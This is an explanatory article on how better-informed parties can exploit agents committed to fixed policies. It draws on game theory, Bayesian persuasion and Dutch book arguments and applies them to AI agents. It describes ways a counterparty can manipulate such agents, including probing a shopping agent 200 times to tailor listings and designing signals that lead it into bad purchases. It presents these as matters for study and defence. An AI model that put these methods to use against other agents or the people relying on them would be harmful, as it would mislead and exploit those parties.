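# Exploitation of policy-committed AI agents by better-informed counterparties

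## What is a policy-committed agent, and when has it been exploited?

A policy-committed agent enters an interaction with its response to every possible situation already fixed, and keeps to those responses even when another would by then look better. It may be a person under contract, a firm with a published price list, a government with a declared doctrine, or software. Because its behaviour is predictable, a counterparty who knows more than it does can sometimes create a situation in which the fixed response leaves the agent worse off. The theory of when this works and how an agent can prevent it comes mostly from economics, game theory and decision theory, and much of it predates the AI systems people now apply it to.

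With its "Endless Shrimp" deal, the restaurant chain Red Lobster promised to keep serving diners who knew their own appetites when the chain did not. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems deal with one another, cites the deal as a commitment that others could exploit by adapting to it. Some have blamed the deal for the company's bankruptcy. Ignorance without commitment is a more familiar problem. In the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970, the seller knows the condition of the car and the buyer does not, and a buyer who cannot trust the seller's word may refuse even a good car. Unlike a committed buyer, however, Akerlof's buyer can reconsider at every step.

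### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every situation the agent may observe. "Buy if the inspection report is clean, otherwise refuse" is a policy, and so is "play rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each". An agent commits to a policy by making departure from it impossible or heavily penalized, and the commitment is credible if the other side believes the agent will follow through. *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sayin and Başar, 2019) uses the term policy commitment when one side, informed or uninformed, fixes its strategy beforehand and the other reacts with knowledge of it. Economists call the side that commits the Stackelberg leader and the side that sees the commitment and replies the Stackelberg follower. Leading refers to timing, so the leader can easily be the party that knows less.

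Suppose a purchasing agent is offered a series of lots of goods, and three in ten are good. The agent gains 1 from buying a good lot and loses 1 from buying a bad one. If it refuses to deal, it gets its outside option, which is 0. The seller knows the quality of each lot and wants a sale either way. The agent's prior, the probability it assigns to a lot being good before considering any evidence, is 0.3. After reading an inspection report, it updates this to a posterior, which may be higher or lower. Ex ante, meaning before any report or private information arrives, buying is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, so an agent with no other information should refuse.

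### Why an AI system can count as committed

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and in an ordinary deployment these do not change while the model is negotiating. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same observation about AI agents in general. Source code determines what they do, so another party can in some cases predict them by reading the code or running a copy. A model is committed to the extent that training or instructions hold it to a response that fresh reasoning would abandon. Fixed weights alone do not ensure this, because a model with fixed weights can still reason afresh about each offer and may drop a bad deal once it recognises one.

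Randomness does not necessarily hide the policy either. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Knowing those probabilities doesn't help an opponent, but one who can also predict the robot's random draws wins every round.

Developers publish some of the binding rules. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, point to OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains rules that neither developers nor users can override, and to the "hard constraints" in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They treat such restrictions as commitment devices and model them with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. The restriction is attractive because a user whose AI can only cooperate no longer has to persuade anyone of her good intentions. But selfish counterparties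 can also see the restriction, and they remain free to defect against her.

Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so a counterparty can use what it learns from one copy on the next. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 16 language models on open questions, such as naming a city or a letter. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time and two people matched 31% of the time. When differing answers earned the reward, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. By its formula, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. That comparison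 covers only small open models on questions about common misconceptions, so the figures may not carry over to stronger systems.

Finally, a counterparty can test an agent repeatedly before dealing with it. In an experiment in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), the researchers sent a shopping agent through the same mock store 200 times, shuffling the positions of eight products and recording what it bought. They then gave those purchase shares to a second model, working for one of the sellers, and asked it to rewrite that seller's listing to appeal to the shopper without inventing any features. Human salespeople also study their customers, but they cannot repeat a visit 200 times with a customer who remembers none of the earlier ones. Even without deliberate testing, Sayin and Başar expect adversaries to eventually learn any widely deployed defence, and recommend choosing a policy on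 the assumption that the opponent knows it.

### What the counterparty knows, and what it can do with it

The counterparty's private information may concern the state of the world, its own aims or the agent's policy. In the purchasing case, the seller knows the quality of the lot and whether it hopes to trade for years or plans to disappear after one sale. If it has practised against a copy of the agent, it also knows the agent's policy, possibly better than the agent's owner does. These differences matter for defence because an honest inspection establishes the quality of the lot but doesn't reveal the seller's plans.

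The counterparty can profit from this in three ways. It can choose the signals from which the agent learns about the world. It can choose which offers to make, and so determine which decisions the agent faces. Or it can misrepresent itself so that the agent gives it a response meant for someone else.

All of them work on the purchasing agent if its policy is careless enough. Suppose the policy is to buy on a clean inspection report, and the owner wrote it when the inspectors were independent. If the seller can now choose the inspector and picks one who passes everything, every lot sells and the agent averages −0.4. If the policy relies instead on the agent's own quick weight check, the seller can keep the good lots for other customers and present only bad lots of the right weight. The agent then loses 1 each time, although nobody has tampered with the evidence or told it anything false. If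 the agent waives its checks for long-standing partners, a stranger who passes for one can sell it anything.

### Exploitation and forgone surplus

Strictly, an agent is exploited when the counterparty's choices cause its expected result to fall below its outside option. A bad purchase alone doesn't meet this definition. An agent whose honest inspector is right nine times in ten will buy some bad lots and still average 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.2 per lot, well above what it would get by refusing. An agent that buys blind from a seller who hands over the next lot on the pile averages −0.4, but this isn't exploitation either, because the loss comes from the agent's own policy and not from the seller's choices.

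Forgone surplus is milder than exploitation. An agent forgoes surplus when it does no worse than its outside option but would have gained more under another available policy. A purchasing agent that refuses every lot gets 0 whatever the seller does, so no seller can exploit it. But if a free and honest inspection was available, the agent has given up 0.3 per lot, because it could have bought the three good lots in ten and refused the rest. Many theoretical results about predictable agents establish only forgone surplus, though they are easily misread as showing exploitation.

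Avoiding exploitation depends on the agent actually being able to refuse to deal. In Ao and Wu's basic model, nobody can decline to play, and a user of the constrained AI who meets a defector gets the worst of the four possible payoffs. Ao and Wu then let people turn a partner away after seeing which AI the partner uses. This adds an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the constrained AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not, so the exploitation stops. Other equilibria still favour the selfish.

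### Why anyone would commit

If predictability is dangerous, an agent needs a reason to accept it. The standard reason is that a leader can shape the follower's reply. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this game, in which the leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
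| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can bind itself to Down and show that it has, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 2. Just announcing Down would fail, because the follower knows that the leader would then want to switch to Up and collect 3. The leader does better still by committing to choose at random, with a 49% chance of Up and a 51% chance of Down. The follower still prefers Right, and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This average approaches 2.5 as the chance of Up approaches 50%.

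Conitzer also explains why the best such commitment never hurts. The leader could always commit to the strategy it would play in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The follower's equilibrium reply would still be a best reply, so the leader can do at least as well as before if ties break in its favour. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a general version that deals with ties. They showed that, taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs under commitment are at least as high as its equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

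This guarantee covers only the best commitment, chosen from lotteries over actions as well as single actions, by a leader who knows the follower's payoffs. Committing to a single action can be disastrous. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who commits to Rock loses to any opponent who responds with Paper. There is also no particular reason to expect the best commitment from an agent whose policy came from a training run or from a rulebook written for another purpose.

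### When free information helps and when it hurts

A purchasing agent might hope to protect itself simply by learning more. For an agent on its own this is sound. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing. In the notation of Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, lightly simplified, where E ranges over the things the agent might learn and f over the actions open to it:

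Σ p(E) · max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

The left side is the value of learning first and then picking the best action, and the right side is the value of picking now. The left side is never smaller, because whatever the agent learns, it can still take the action it would have taken anyway. For the purchasing agent with an honest inspector, the left side is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 and the right side is 0.

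Good's proof also covers evidence from interested parties, provided the agent is clear about what the evidence is. In Neth's example, a charming stranger at the racetrack offers a bettor a tip. The bettor learns that the stranger said "horse A", not that horse A will win. The same reasoning applies to Bayesian persuasion, the basic model in which a sender commits to a rule for choosing signals and a receiver knows the rule and updates correctly. The receiver may forgo surplus, but the sender cannot make it worse off than if it had ignored the signals.

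The proof assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the facts it is betting on, and that the agent is certain it will update by conditionalising, which means adopting as its new probabilities the ones it previously held conditional on the evidence. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of that, and shows that an agent that doubts its own updating can be rationally required to turn down free information. In the purchasing case, suppose the agent expects that after an inspection it will buy every good lot but also, through some fault in its response, half of the bad ones. Inspecting is then worth 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, so it is better to refuse the lot without inspecting it. A committed agent with a badly written rule for handling evidence is in the same position, whether or not it doubts its own updating.

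With a second player, information can leave an agent worse off, because others may act differently once they know what the agent knows. In Conitzer's game, the follower gets 1 when it moves blind but only about 0.5 when it has seen the leader's lottery. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes the same effect wherever moving first is an advantage, with the second mover worse off for seeing the first move. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of nearly every pattern of gain and loss, including information that benefits only the player who does not receive it and information that harms both. Zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, are the exception, but only under certain conditions.

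A guessing game due to Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, has a well-meaning AI adviser do the damage. The world is in state A or state B with equal probability. A defender may guess the state or decline to guess, while an attacker simultaneously chooses L or R. The defender's payoff comes first:

| | Defender guesses right | Defender declines | Defender guesses wrong |
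|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays L | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | −10, 0 |
| Attacker plays R | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | −10, 0 |

An uninformed defender should decline, since a blind guess averages −4 against L and −3 against R. The attacker knows this and picks R, so the defender gets 3. If an adviser sees the state, can tell the defender privately, and wants the defender to do well, it will always tell, because a correct guess beats declining by 1 against both L and R. The attacker foresees this and switches to L, so the defender guesses correctly and gets 2 instead of 3.

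The attacker earns 1 in both versions, so the adviser's presence lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and benefits nobody. By the strict definition this is not exploitation, because declining would have guaranteed the defender at least 1 and the defender gets 2. The harm comes from the attacker knowing that the defender is informed. If the adviser had spoken without the attacker suspecting that an adviser existed, the attacker would have stayed with R and the defender would have earned 4. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected on these grounds to the usual accounts of such cases, which compare the equilibria of two different games. If one embeds both situations in a single larger game and refines only one player's information, that player cannot end up worse off in equilibrium.

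The adviser's promise to stay silent would restore the defender's payoff of 3 if the attacker believed it. The attacker has no reason to, because if it trusted the promise and played R, the adviser could raise the defender's payoff from 3 to 4 by speaking. Only a commitment made before the adviser sees the state restores the payoff of 3, so Mattsson and colleagues read the example as one about the value of commitment. Some decision theorists would build this kind of commitment into the agent itself, so that it follows the policy that was best by its prior, whatever it later observes. They call such an agent updateless.

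The loss can be much larger when the adviser speaks in public. In a companion example from the same paper, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know which, so it chooses a minor attack that leaves the defender with 2. An AI adviser that knows the defender's type and can prove it publicly will announce strength whenever it can, because a strong defender known to be strong suffers no attack and gets 3. The attacker then infers weakness from silence and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, while the attacker's rises from 1.5 to 2.5. A binding rule never to disclose, adopted before the AI learns the type, would restore the defender's payoff to 2.

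## What can a better-informed party gain by choosing what the agent learns?

A seller that never lies to the purchasing agent can still double its sales by deciding what the agent finds out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far this kind of influence can go. In its example, a prosecutor who wants convictions must report honestly to a judge. Both know that three defendants in ten are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The purchasing agent is in the judge's position because three lots in ten are good, and buying breaks even when the posterior probability that a lot is good is 0.5.

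The seller has an advantage because it chooses the test for the lot and the agent has no test of its own. This holds even if the seller knows no more about the lot than the agent does when it makes that choice.

### How the seller designs a signal

A signal rule sets the probability of each possible report in each state of the world. For example, an honest inspector passes every good lot and fails every bad one, a useless inspector passes everything, and a lenient inspector passes every good lot and some bad ones. The seller chooses the rule and must give the agent the test result, whatever it is. The agent knows exactly how lenient the test is.

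If the test passes every good lot and a share b of the bad ones, a pass moves the agent's posterior to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7b)

and a fail moves it to 0. With b = 0 a pass proves that the lot is good, and with b = 1 it leaves the agent at 0.3, where it started.

Under any signal rule, the agent's posteriors, weighted by how often each arises, must average to the prior. The seller therefore cannot raise the agent's estimate of some lots without lowering its estimate of others. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this averaging condition Bayes plausibility, and they proved that it is the only limit the agent's rationality imposes. Any set of posteriors whose weighted average is 0.3 can come from some signal rule, so the seller can choose the posteriors and their frequencies directly instead of designing tests.

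Two reports that lead to the same action can be merged into one, so the seller loses nothing by issuing only the recommendations "buy" and "refuse", as long as the agent is willing to follow them. The agent will follow "buy" only if its posterior after that recommendation is at least 0.5. Setting the expression above equal to 0.5 gives 0.7b = 0.3, so b = 3/7. The seller recommends every good lot and 3/7 of the bad ones, so it sells 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of the time, compared with 30% under an honest inspection. It cannot sell more often than that, because every sale needs a posterior of at least 0.5, and more sales would push the average posterior above the prior of 0.3.

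Out of ten lots, the agent now buys three good ones and three bad ones, and nets zero. It misses only the 0.3 per lot that an honest inspection would have given it, so this is forgone surplus, not exploitation. When the agent refuses a lot, it knows the lot is bad. When it buys, the lot is equally likely to be good or bad, so it is indifferent between buying and refusing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is typical of the sender's best signal. The receiver is certain its action is right when it takes the one the sender likes least, and indifferent when it takes one the sender prefers.

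### The concave envelope

A graph of the seller's payoff against the agent's posterior shows how much the seller can gain, even with more actions or stranger payoffs. In the purchasing case, the payoff is 0 below a posterior of 0.5 and 1 from there on. A signal splits the prior into several posteriors, so the seller's expected payoff is an average of points on the graph, and it can reach any height on a straight line joining two of them. The seller's best expected payoff at each prior is the height of the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. The economists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler earlier used the same construction for repeated games in which only one player knows which game is being played.

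The envelope also shows that persuasion is worthless when the seller's payoff is already concave in the agent's belief, so silence is best. When the payoff is convex, full disclosure is best. In the purchasing case, the seller gains because small changes in belief around 0.3 do not change the agent's action. The agent was going to refuse anyway, so bad news loses no sale, while good news can win one. If the agent instead bought a quantity proportional to its posterior, the seller's payoff would be linear in that belief, and no signal would raise expected sales. This would be a poor remedy, because the agent would then buy some of every lot it expected to lose on.

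### What happens when the agent's prior is wrong

If the agent's prior is correct, Bayesian persuasion cannot leave it worse off than its outside option, because its posterior matches the real frequency of good lots.

Suppose instead that only one lot in ten is now good. The agent's prior stays at 0.3 because its designer set it from old records, but the seller knows the true rate and uses the same signal as before. After each "buy" report, the agent computes a posterior of 0.5 and buys. The seller is recommending 0.1 + 0.9 × 3/7, or about 49%, of all lots, and only about one in five of those is good. The agent averages 0.1 − 0.9 × 3/7, a loss of about 0.29 per lot. Without the reports it would have refused every lot and got 0, so this is exploitation in the strict sense, even though every report followed the announced rule.

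The size of the loss has a simple form. If the agent's prior is q, below 0.5, and the true rate is p, the seller's best signal passes a share q/(1 − q) of the bad lots. The agent's average result is then

p − (1 − p) · q/(1 − q) = (p − q)/(1 − q)

which is negative exactly when the agent is too optimistic. With a prior of 0.3 and a true rate of 0.5, the agent would gain 0.29 per lot. Pessimism helps here because the seller has to offer stronger evidence to make a sale, much as it would if the agent had committed beforehand to a stricter threshold. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, treat the general problem of a sender and receiver who start from different beliefs.

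Good's theorem on free evidence does not protect an agent from a counterparty that chooses what it learns, because the value of the evidence is calculated from the agent's own probabilities, under which the agent expects to break even. An agent committed to its prior keeps buying even though, after twenty purchases, it has typically found four good lots where it expected ten. An agent free to revise its prior would soon notice from this shortfall that something was wrong.

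### Can the seller bind itself?

All of this assumes that the seller sticks to its rule, even when the test marks a bad lot "refuse" and the seller would rather say "buy". Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with examples in which something binds the sender. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals accept only trials registered before the first patient enrolled. In other cases the receiver sees the result directly, as with a trial version of software. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more, so the seller's sales cannot exceed 60%.

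At the other extreme, the seller can make any claim but cannot prove it. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, note that the judge then ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent buys nothing. Their main theorem shows that, with finitely many states and actions and apart from knife-edge payoffs, the sender gains from commitment exactly when its best signal has to randomise. The seller's signal randomises because it passes some bad lots and fails other identical ones. If the seller had to treat identical lots alike, the best it could do would be to commit to an honest report, which would give it sales of 30%.

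Many real sellers fall between these extremes. They cannot forge a test result, but they can run several tests and hide the results they dislike. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) models a sender that runs tests in private and shows whichever results it likes to a receiver who doesn't know how many it ran. Despite the receiver's suspicion, there is an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as under full commitment, provided that the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response unwelcome enough to deter the sender from showing anything unexpected. The second condition always holds for a seller that only cares about making the sale.

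In the purchasing case, suppose the seller can run one test or two, with equal probability. It uses a test that passes every good lot and 32% of bad ones, and it shows a pass whenever it has one. A bad lot gets a pass 32% of the time from a single test and 54% of the time from two, which averages to the same 3/7 as before. If the agent ignored the possibility of hidden failures, it would put the chance of a good lot at 0.57 after seeing a pass. Because it allows for them, it puts the chance at 0.5 and still buys. The seller must use a stricter test because it can hide results, but it sells 60% of lots and the agent nets zero, as under commitment.

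An agent whose policy is to take each report at face value does much worse, because the seller can run the original 3/7 test twice and show a pass if either run produces one. Two thirds of bad lots then pass, and the agent loses about 0.17 per lot even though its prior is correct. With enough repetitions almost every bad lot passes, and the loss approaches 0.4, the same as buying without any test. To be safe, the agent therefore needs both the right prior and a correct understanding of how the evidence reached it.

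In Arieli and Stewart's equilibrium, the seller can sell exactly 60% in the purchasing case only if it is certain to be able to run a test. A seller with a good lot and no test has to stay silent, and the agent cannot reward silence, because every seller with a failed test would then stay silent too. A 5% chance of having no test reduces sales only slightly, from 60% to 57%.

### When secret tests hurt the seller

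Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, found cases in which the sender loses more than that by being able to run secret tests. In their model, the sender first runs a public test and may then be able to run more in private. Their motivating case is the drug industry, where companies sometimes conceal or delay the results of trials they run after approval. They cite a count in which 40.9% of the 4,209 trials due to report to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year.

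Their example needs a third action. Let the purchasing agent refuse, place a small order or place a large one, and let these be worth 0, 2 and 3 to the seller. The small order is best for the agent when its posterior is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the large one above that. With a prior of 0.3, the seller's best results depend as follows on what it can bind itself to:

| What the seller can do | Buy or refuse: share of lots sold | Three order sizes: seller's average payoff |
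|---|---|---|
| Make claims nobody can check | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the quality of every lot | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Choose the test after learning the lot's quality | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Run a public test, with an even chance of one secret test afterwards | 0.6 | 1.575 |
| Bind itself fully | 0.6 | 1.8 |

With full commitment, the seller brings the agent to a posterior of 1/3 nine times in ten, wins a small order each time, and averages 1.8. But suppose the seller might have a spare test. At a posterior of 1/3, a seller with a spare test would run a conclusive one and show the result only if the lot turned out to be good, which would turn the small order into a large one. The agent knows this, so when it sees no such proof, its posterior falls below 1/3 and it refuses to order.

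Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender could not gain by revealing any of the states that the belief leaves open. Suppose the sender's best signal produces a belief that is not credible. If payoffs are ordered as they are here, and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many secret tests the sender can run, the sender earns less than its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The paper's formula gives the 1.575 in the table. To earn even that much, the seller must sometimes bring the agent to a posterior of 2/3, where the agent strictly prefers buying to refusing and so gets part of the surplus.

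The effect depends on the agent not knowing how many extra tests the seller can run. If the agent knew that the seller could run exactly two, the seller could run two worthless ones and show both, proving that it had hidden nothing. The effect also doesn't arise in the original choice between buying and refusing. Under the seller's best signal a good lot always sells, so the seller has nothing to gain from further proof, and some equilibrium still gives it 60%.

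The two papers seem to disagree about the three-order case because they make different assumptions about unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem lets the receiver disregard even conclusive proof if it was not expecting any, while Dai and colleagues require the receiver to rule out whatever the proof excludes. When Arieli and Stewart add that requirement, their condition for sellers of this kind coincides with credibility. The looser assumption is quite realistic for a policy-committed agent. A procurement rule that accepts only the standard certificate ignores unexpected proof by design. The seller then has no reason to run a secret test, and it regains its 1.8 at the agent's expense.

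### Sellers who already know, and buyers who refuse when indifferent

A seller may well know what is in the crate before it chooses the inspector, so its choice can reveal something about the contents. *Informed Information Design* (Koessler and Skreta, 2022) analyses this case using the prosecutor, who now knows whether the defendant is guilty before choosing the investigation.

With two actions, the original solution still holds. A seller with a good lot is already certain to make a sale, so only a seller with a bad lot could gain by asking for a different inspector, and the agent can treat the request as a sign of a bad lot. With three order sizes, the solution no longer holds, because a seller with a good lot gets only a small order under the 1.8 signal and would rather prove the quality and get a large one. Koessler and Skreta look for signals that no informed sender would want to abandon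 in this way. The best of them brings the agent to a posterior of either 0 or 2/3, and the seller averages 1.35. Strictly speaking, the 1.8 signal remains an equilibrium if the agent responds to any other choice of inspector by concluding that the lot is bad, whatever the inspector then finds. Koessler and Skreta reject such beliefs as unreasonable, but here too a rigid enough policy could produce the same behaviour.

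The seller's signal leaves the purchasing agent exactly indifferent every time it buys. Refusing to buy when indifferent would gain the agent almost nothing, because the seller can respond by passing 42% of bad lots instead of 42.9%. The agent's posterior after a pass then rises just above 0.5, so it buys 59.4% of the time and earns 0.006 per lot.

*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that the sender usually gets its full payoff however the receiver breaks ties. With finitely many states and actions, this holds if every action is the receiver's single best choice at some belief. It can fail when a judge considers life imprisonment and the death penalty equally fitting for the guilty, and the prosecutor prefers an acquittal to an execution. No evidence can break that tie, and if the judge resolves it against the prosecutor, the usual best signal gives the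 prosecutor −0.5 instead of 0.5, and the prosecutor does better to reveal nothing. The paper also shows that if there is a small chance that the sender can secretly replace the report, a sender that cares only about the receiver's action still gets nearly its full commitment payoff in every equilibrium, for almost all receiver payoffs.

### When truthful information is wrongful

A seller that tells the truth to an agent with a correct prior leaves the agent no worse off than if they had never met. *Exploitative informing*, a philosophy paper forthcoming in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, argues that this can still be exploitative in the moral sense, which does not require making the agent worse off.

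Its example applies the prosecutor's numbers to a land court. Every week a company, BigFarm, claims some small farm's land, and 30% of its claims are valid. It offers the judge an experiment that always supports a valid claim and supports an invalid one with probability 3/7. The judge accepts, updates correctly and finds for BigFarm 60% of the time. Her chance of reaching the right verdict stays at 0.7, because in every hundred cases thirty wrongful awards replace thirty wrongful refusals, so only BigFarm benefits.

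The problem, according to the paper, is that only BigFarm can gather evidence, and it uses this power to steer the judge's verdicts and keep all the gains. Sometimes this also lowers the two parties' combined payoff. For example, if insurance makes a lost case worth 0.5 to BigFarm, its best experiment stays the same and yields a combined 1.5, while full disclosure would yield 1.65.

*Exploitative informing* argues that the judge can be exploited even if she agreed to the experiment and lost nothing by it. Its example is a hiker dying of thirst who accepts lifelong servitude in return for water. The hiker consents and benefits, yet almost everyone would call the bargain exploitative. The paper also draws on the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, who holds that one party in a systematic relationship exploits another when it uses the other's vulnerability to extract a net benefit. The judge is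 vulnerable in this sense because she needs information that only BigFarm can supply and that BigFarm is free to withhold.

The hiker example supports the general point better than it supports the claim about the judge, because the hiker gives up his freedom while the judge gives up nothing she had before. Taking the whole gain from a trade is also not usually wrong in itself. A shop does this when it charges the most a customer is willing to pay. Much of what is disturbing about the land court is the harm to the small farmers, who lose land they own in three cases out of ten and had no say in the experiment. The paper recognises this harm to third parties but holds that the charge of exploitation can be justified without it.

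The informed party has more reason to control what the agent learns when it also sets the terms. BigFarm's own lawyer takes on lawsuits that need 50 hours of work with probability 0.8 and 100 hours otherwise. She counts each hour as a cost of 1 and is paid only if she puts in enough hours. Without further information, she would accept a fee of 75, work 50 hours and expect to gain 0.8 × 75 − 50 = 10. She would decline a fee of 60 because she would expect to lose 2. But BigFarm can offer 60 and promise to tell her, after 50 hours, whether the lawsuit needs more. If it does, she will finish it, because another 50 hours of work earns her 60. Her expected gain at the start is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, just enough for her to accept. BigFarm gets every lawsuit fully prosecuted at a lower fee, and the lawyer's expected gain falls from 10 to 0.

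The paper assumes that both sides share the same prior, so it doesn't cover the clearest wrong, in which a seller knowingly profits from the agent's false belief. Such a seller knows that the agent's prior is out of date and picks a signal that is profitable only because of that error. Each report may be accurate, but the seller chooses not to disclose the true rate, even though doing so would prevent the loss of 0.29 per lot.

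It is not obvious that the receiver may refuse such information, since Good's theorem implies that a receiver with the judge's beliefs cannot expect to do better by refusing the experiment. *Exploitative informing* suggests that she could justify refusing by counting manipulation or unfairness as part of the outcome, or by holding that some offers are permissible to refuse whatever their expected value. It also suggests that receivers may have a duty to gather their own evidence, which would break the sender's monopoly. The purchasing agent has a simpler reason to consider refusing. It nets zero whether or not it reads the seller's reports, so it loses nothing by refusing them, while the seller loses every sale.

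## What can it gain by choosing which offers the agent faces?

A purchasing agent that hires its own inspector no longer depends on the seller's reports, but the seller still chooses what to offer, at what price and when. Philosophers have studied an extreme case, in which a bookmaker who knows only what the agent believes can be certain of winning its money.

### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani, 2015) gives an example in which Alan is 60% confident that all whales are mammals and 50% confident that they are not. A bookmaker sells him one ticket for £0.60 that pays £1 if all whales are mammals, and another for £0.50 that pays £1 if they are not. Alan thinks both prices are fair, but he has paid £1.10 and will get exactly £1 back, so the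 bookmaker makes £0.10 without needing to know anything about whales.

The same trick works on anyone whose betting odds violate the axioms of probability and, with some restrictions on the bets allowed, on no one else. Alan could decline to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, so he is certain to lose only if his policy is to accept every bet that looks fair.

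The philosopher David Lewis devised a version for agents whose beliefs are consistent at every moment but change in the wrong way. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that half of all lots are now good and that the agent's inspector is right seven times in ten. A favourable report should then raise the probability of a good lot from 0.5 to 0.7, and an unfavourable one should lower it to 0.3. The agent's rule instead raises it to 0.9 after a favourable report. Before the report arrives, the bookmaker makes two deals with the agent:

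- It buys a ticket from the agent for 0.7 that pays 1 if the lot is good, on the understanding that an unfavourable report cancels the sale.
- It sells the agent a ticket for 0.1 that pays 0.2 if the report is favourable.

If the report is favourable, the bookmaker sells the first ticket back to the agent for 0.9. The agent loses 0.2 on that ticket and makes 0.1 on the other. If the report is unfavourable, the agent loses the 0.1 it paid for the second ticket. It therefore loses 0.1 either way, even though every price was fair by its own probabilities at the time. An agent that reacts too little can also be exploited. If the rule raised the probability only to 0.6, the bookmaker could sell the agent the first ticket at 0.7, buy it back at 0.6 after a favourable report, and adjust the second ticket so that the agent loses 0.05 either way.

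The scheme depends on commitment. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen observed that the bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit unless the agent has settled on its faulty rule in advance. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* likewise finds no Dutch book against someone who chooses new beliefs only after learning the news, however they choose them.

Lewis's bookmaker knows the agent's rule, sees the report, and can trade both before and after it arrives, but doesn't know the state of the world. Mahtani explains that philosophers withhold this knowledge because a bookmaker who offered a bet on heads only when the coin had landed tails would beat everyone, so the loss would reveal no flaw in anyone's beliefs. The bookmaker also must not know in advance how the agent's beliefs will change. Otherwise, if someone thought a cricket match was 50% likely to be cancelled, the bookmaker could buy a ticket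 from them that pays £1 if the match is cancelled, and sell it back for £0.25 more after storm clouds gather. These restrictions suit a test of rationality, but real counterparties don't have to follow them.

A counterparty that has studied the agent may know the agent's beliefs better than the agent does. In Mahtani's example, Charlotte is exactly 75% confident that London is a capital city, but only 80% sure that this is her level of confidence. She will therefore accept £0.80 in return for a promise to pay £1 if her confidence is 75%. Since it is, she has to pay and loses £0.20 overall. Bets on what the agent is about to choose raise further problems, which belong to decision theory.

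### Why overreaction is dangerous

von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, study a counterparty with fewer powers than Lewis's bookmaker. Chance determines the state of the world, and the agent privately sees a signal about it. The counterparty then offers a menu of contracts, and the agent picks one or refuses them all and gets 0. The counterparty knows the prior, the signal rule and how the agent updates, but it sees neither the signal nor the state, and it makes only one offer. Its aim is to make the agent's average result as low as possible.

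An agent overreacts if it updates from its prior past the correct posterior, and underreacts if its posterior lies between the two. In the inspection example, moving from 0.5 to 0.9 is an overreaction and moving to 0.6 is an underreaction.

The counterparty offers the overreacting agent a single contract, under which the agent gains 1 if the lot is good and loses 4 if it is bad. After a favourable report, the agent believes the lot is good with probability 0.9, so it expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 and accepts. The true probability is 0.7, which makes its actual expected payoff 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. It refuses after an unfavourable report, so it loses an average of 0.25 per offer. Multiplying the stakes by a thousand changes none of the agent's decisions and raises the average loss to 250, which is why von Beringe and Whitmeyer say the loss has no limit. An owner who caps the size of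 each deal limits the loss but doesn't remove it.

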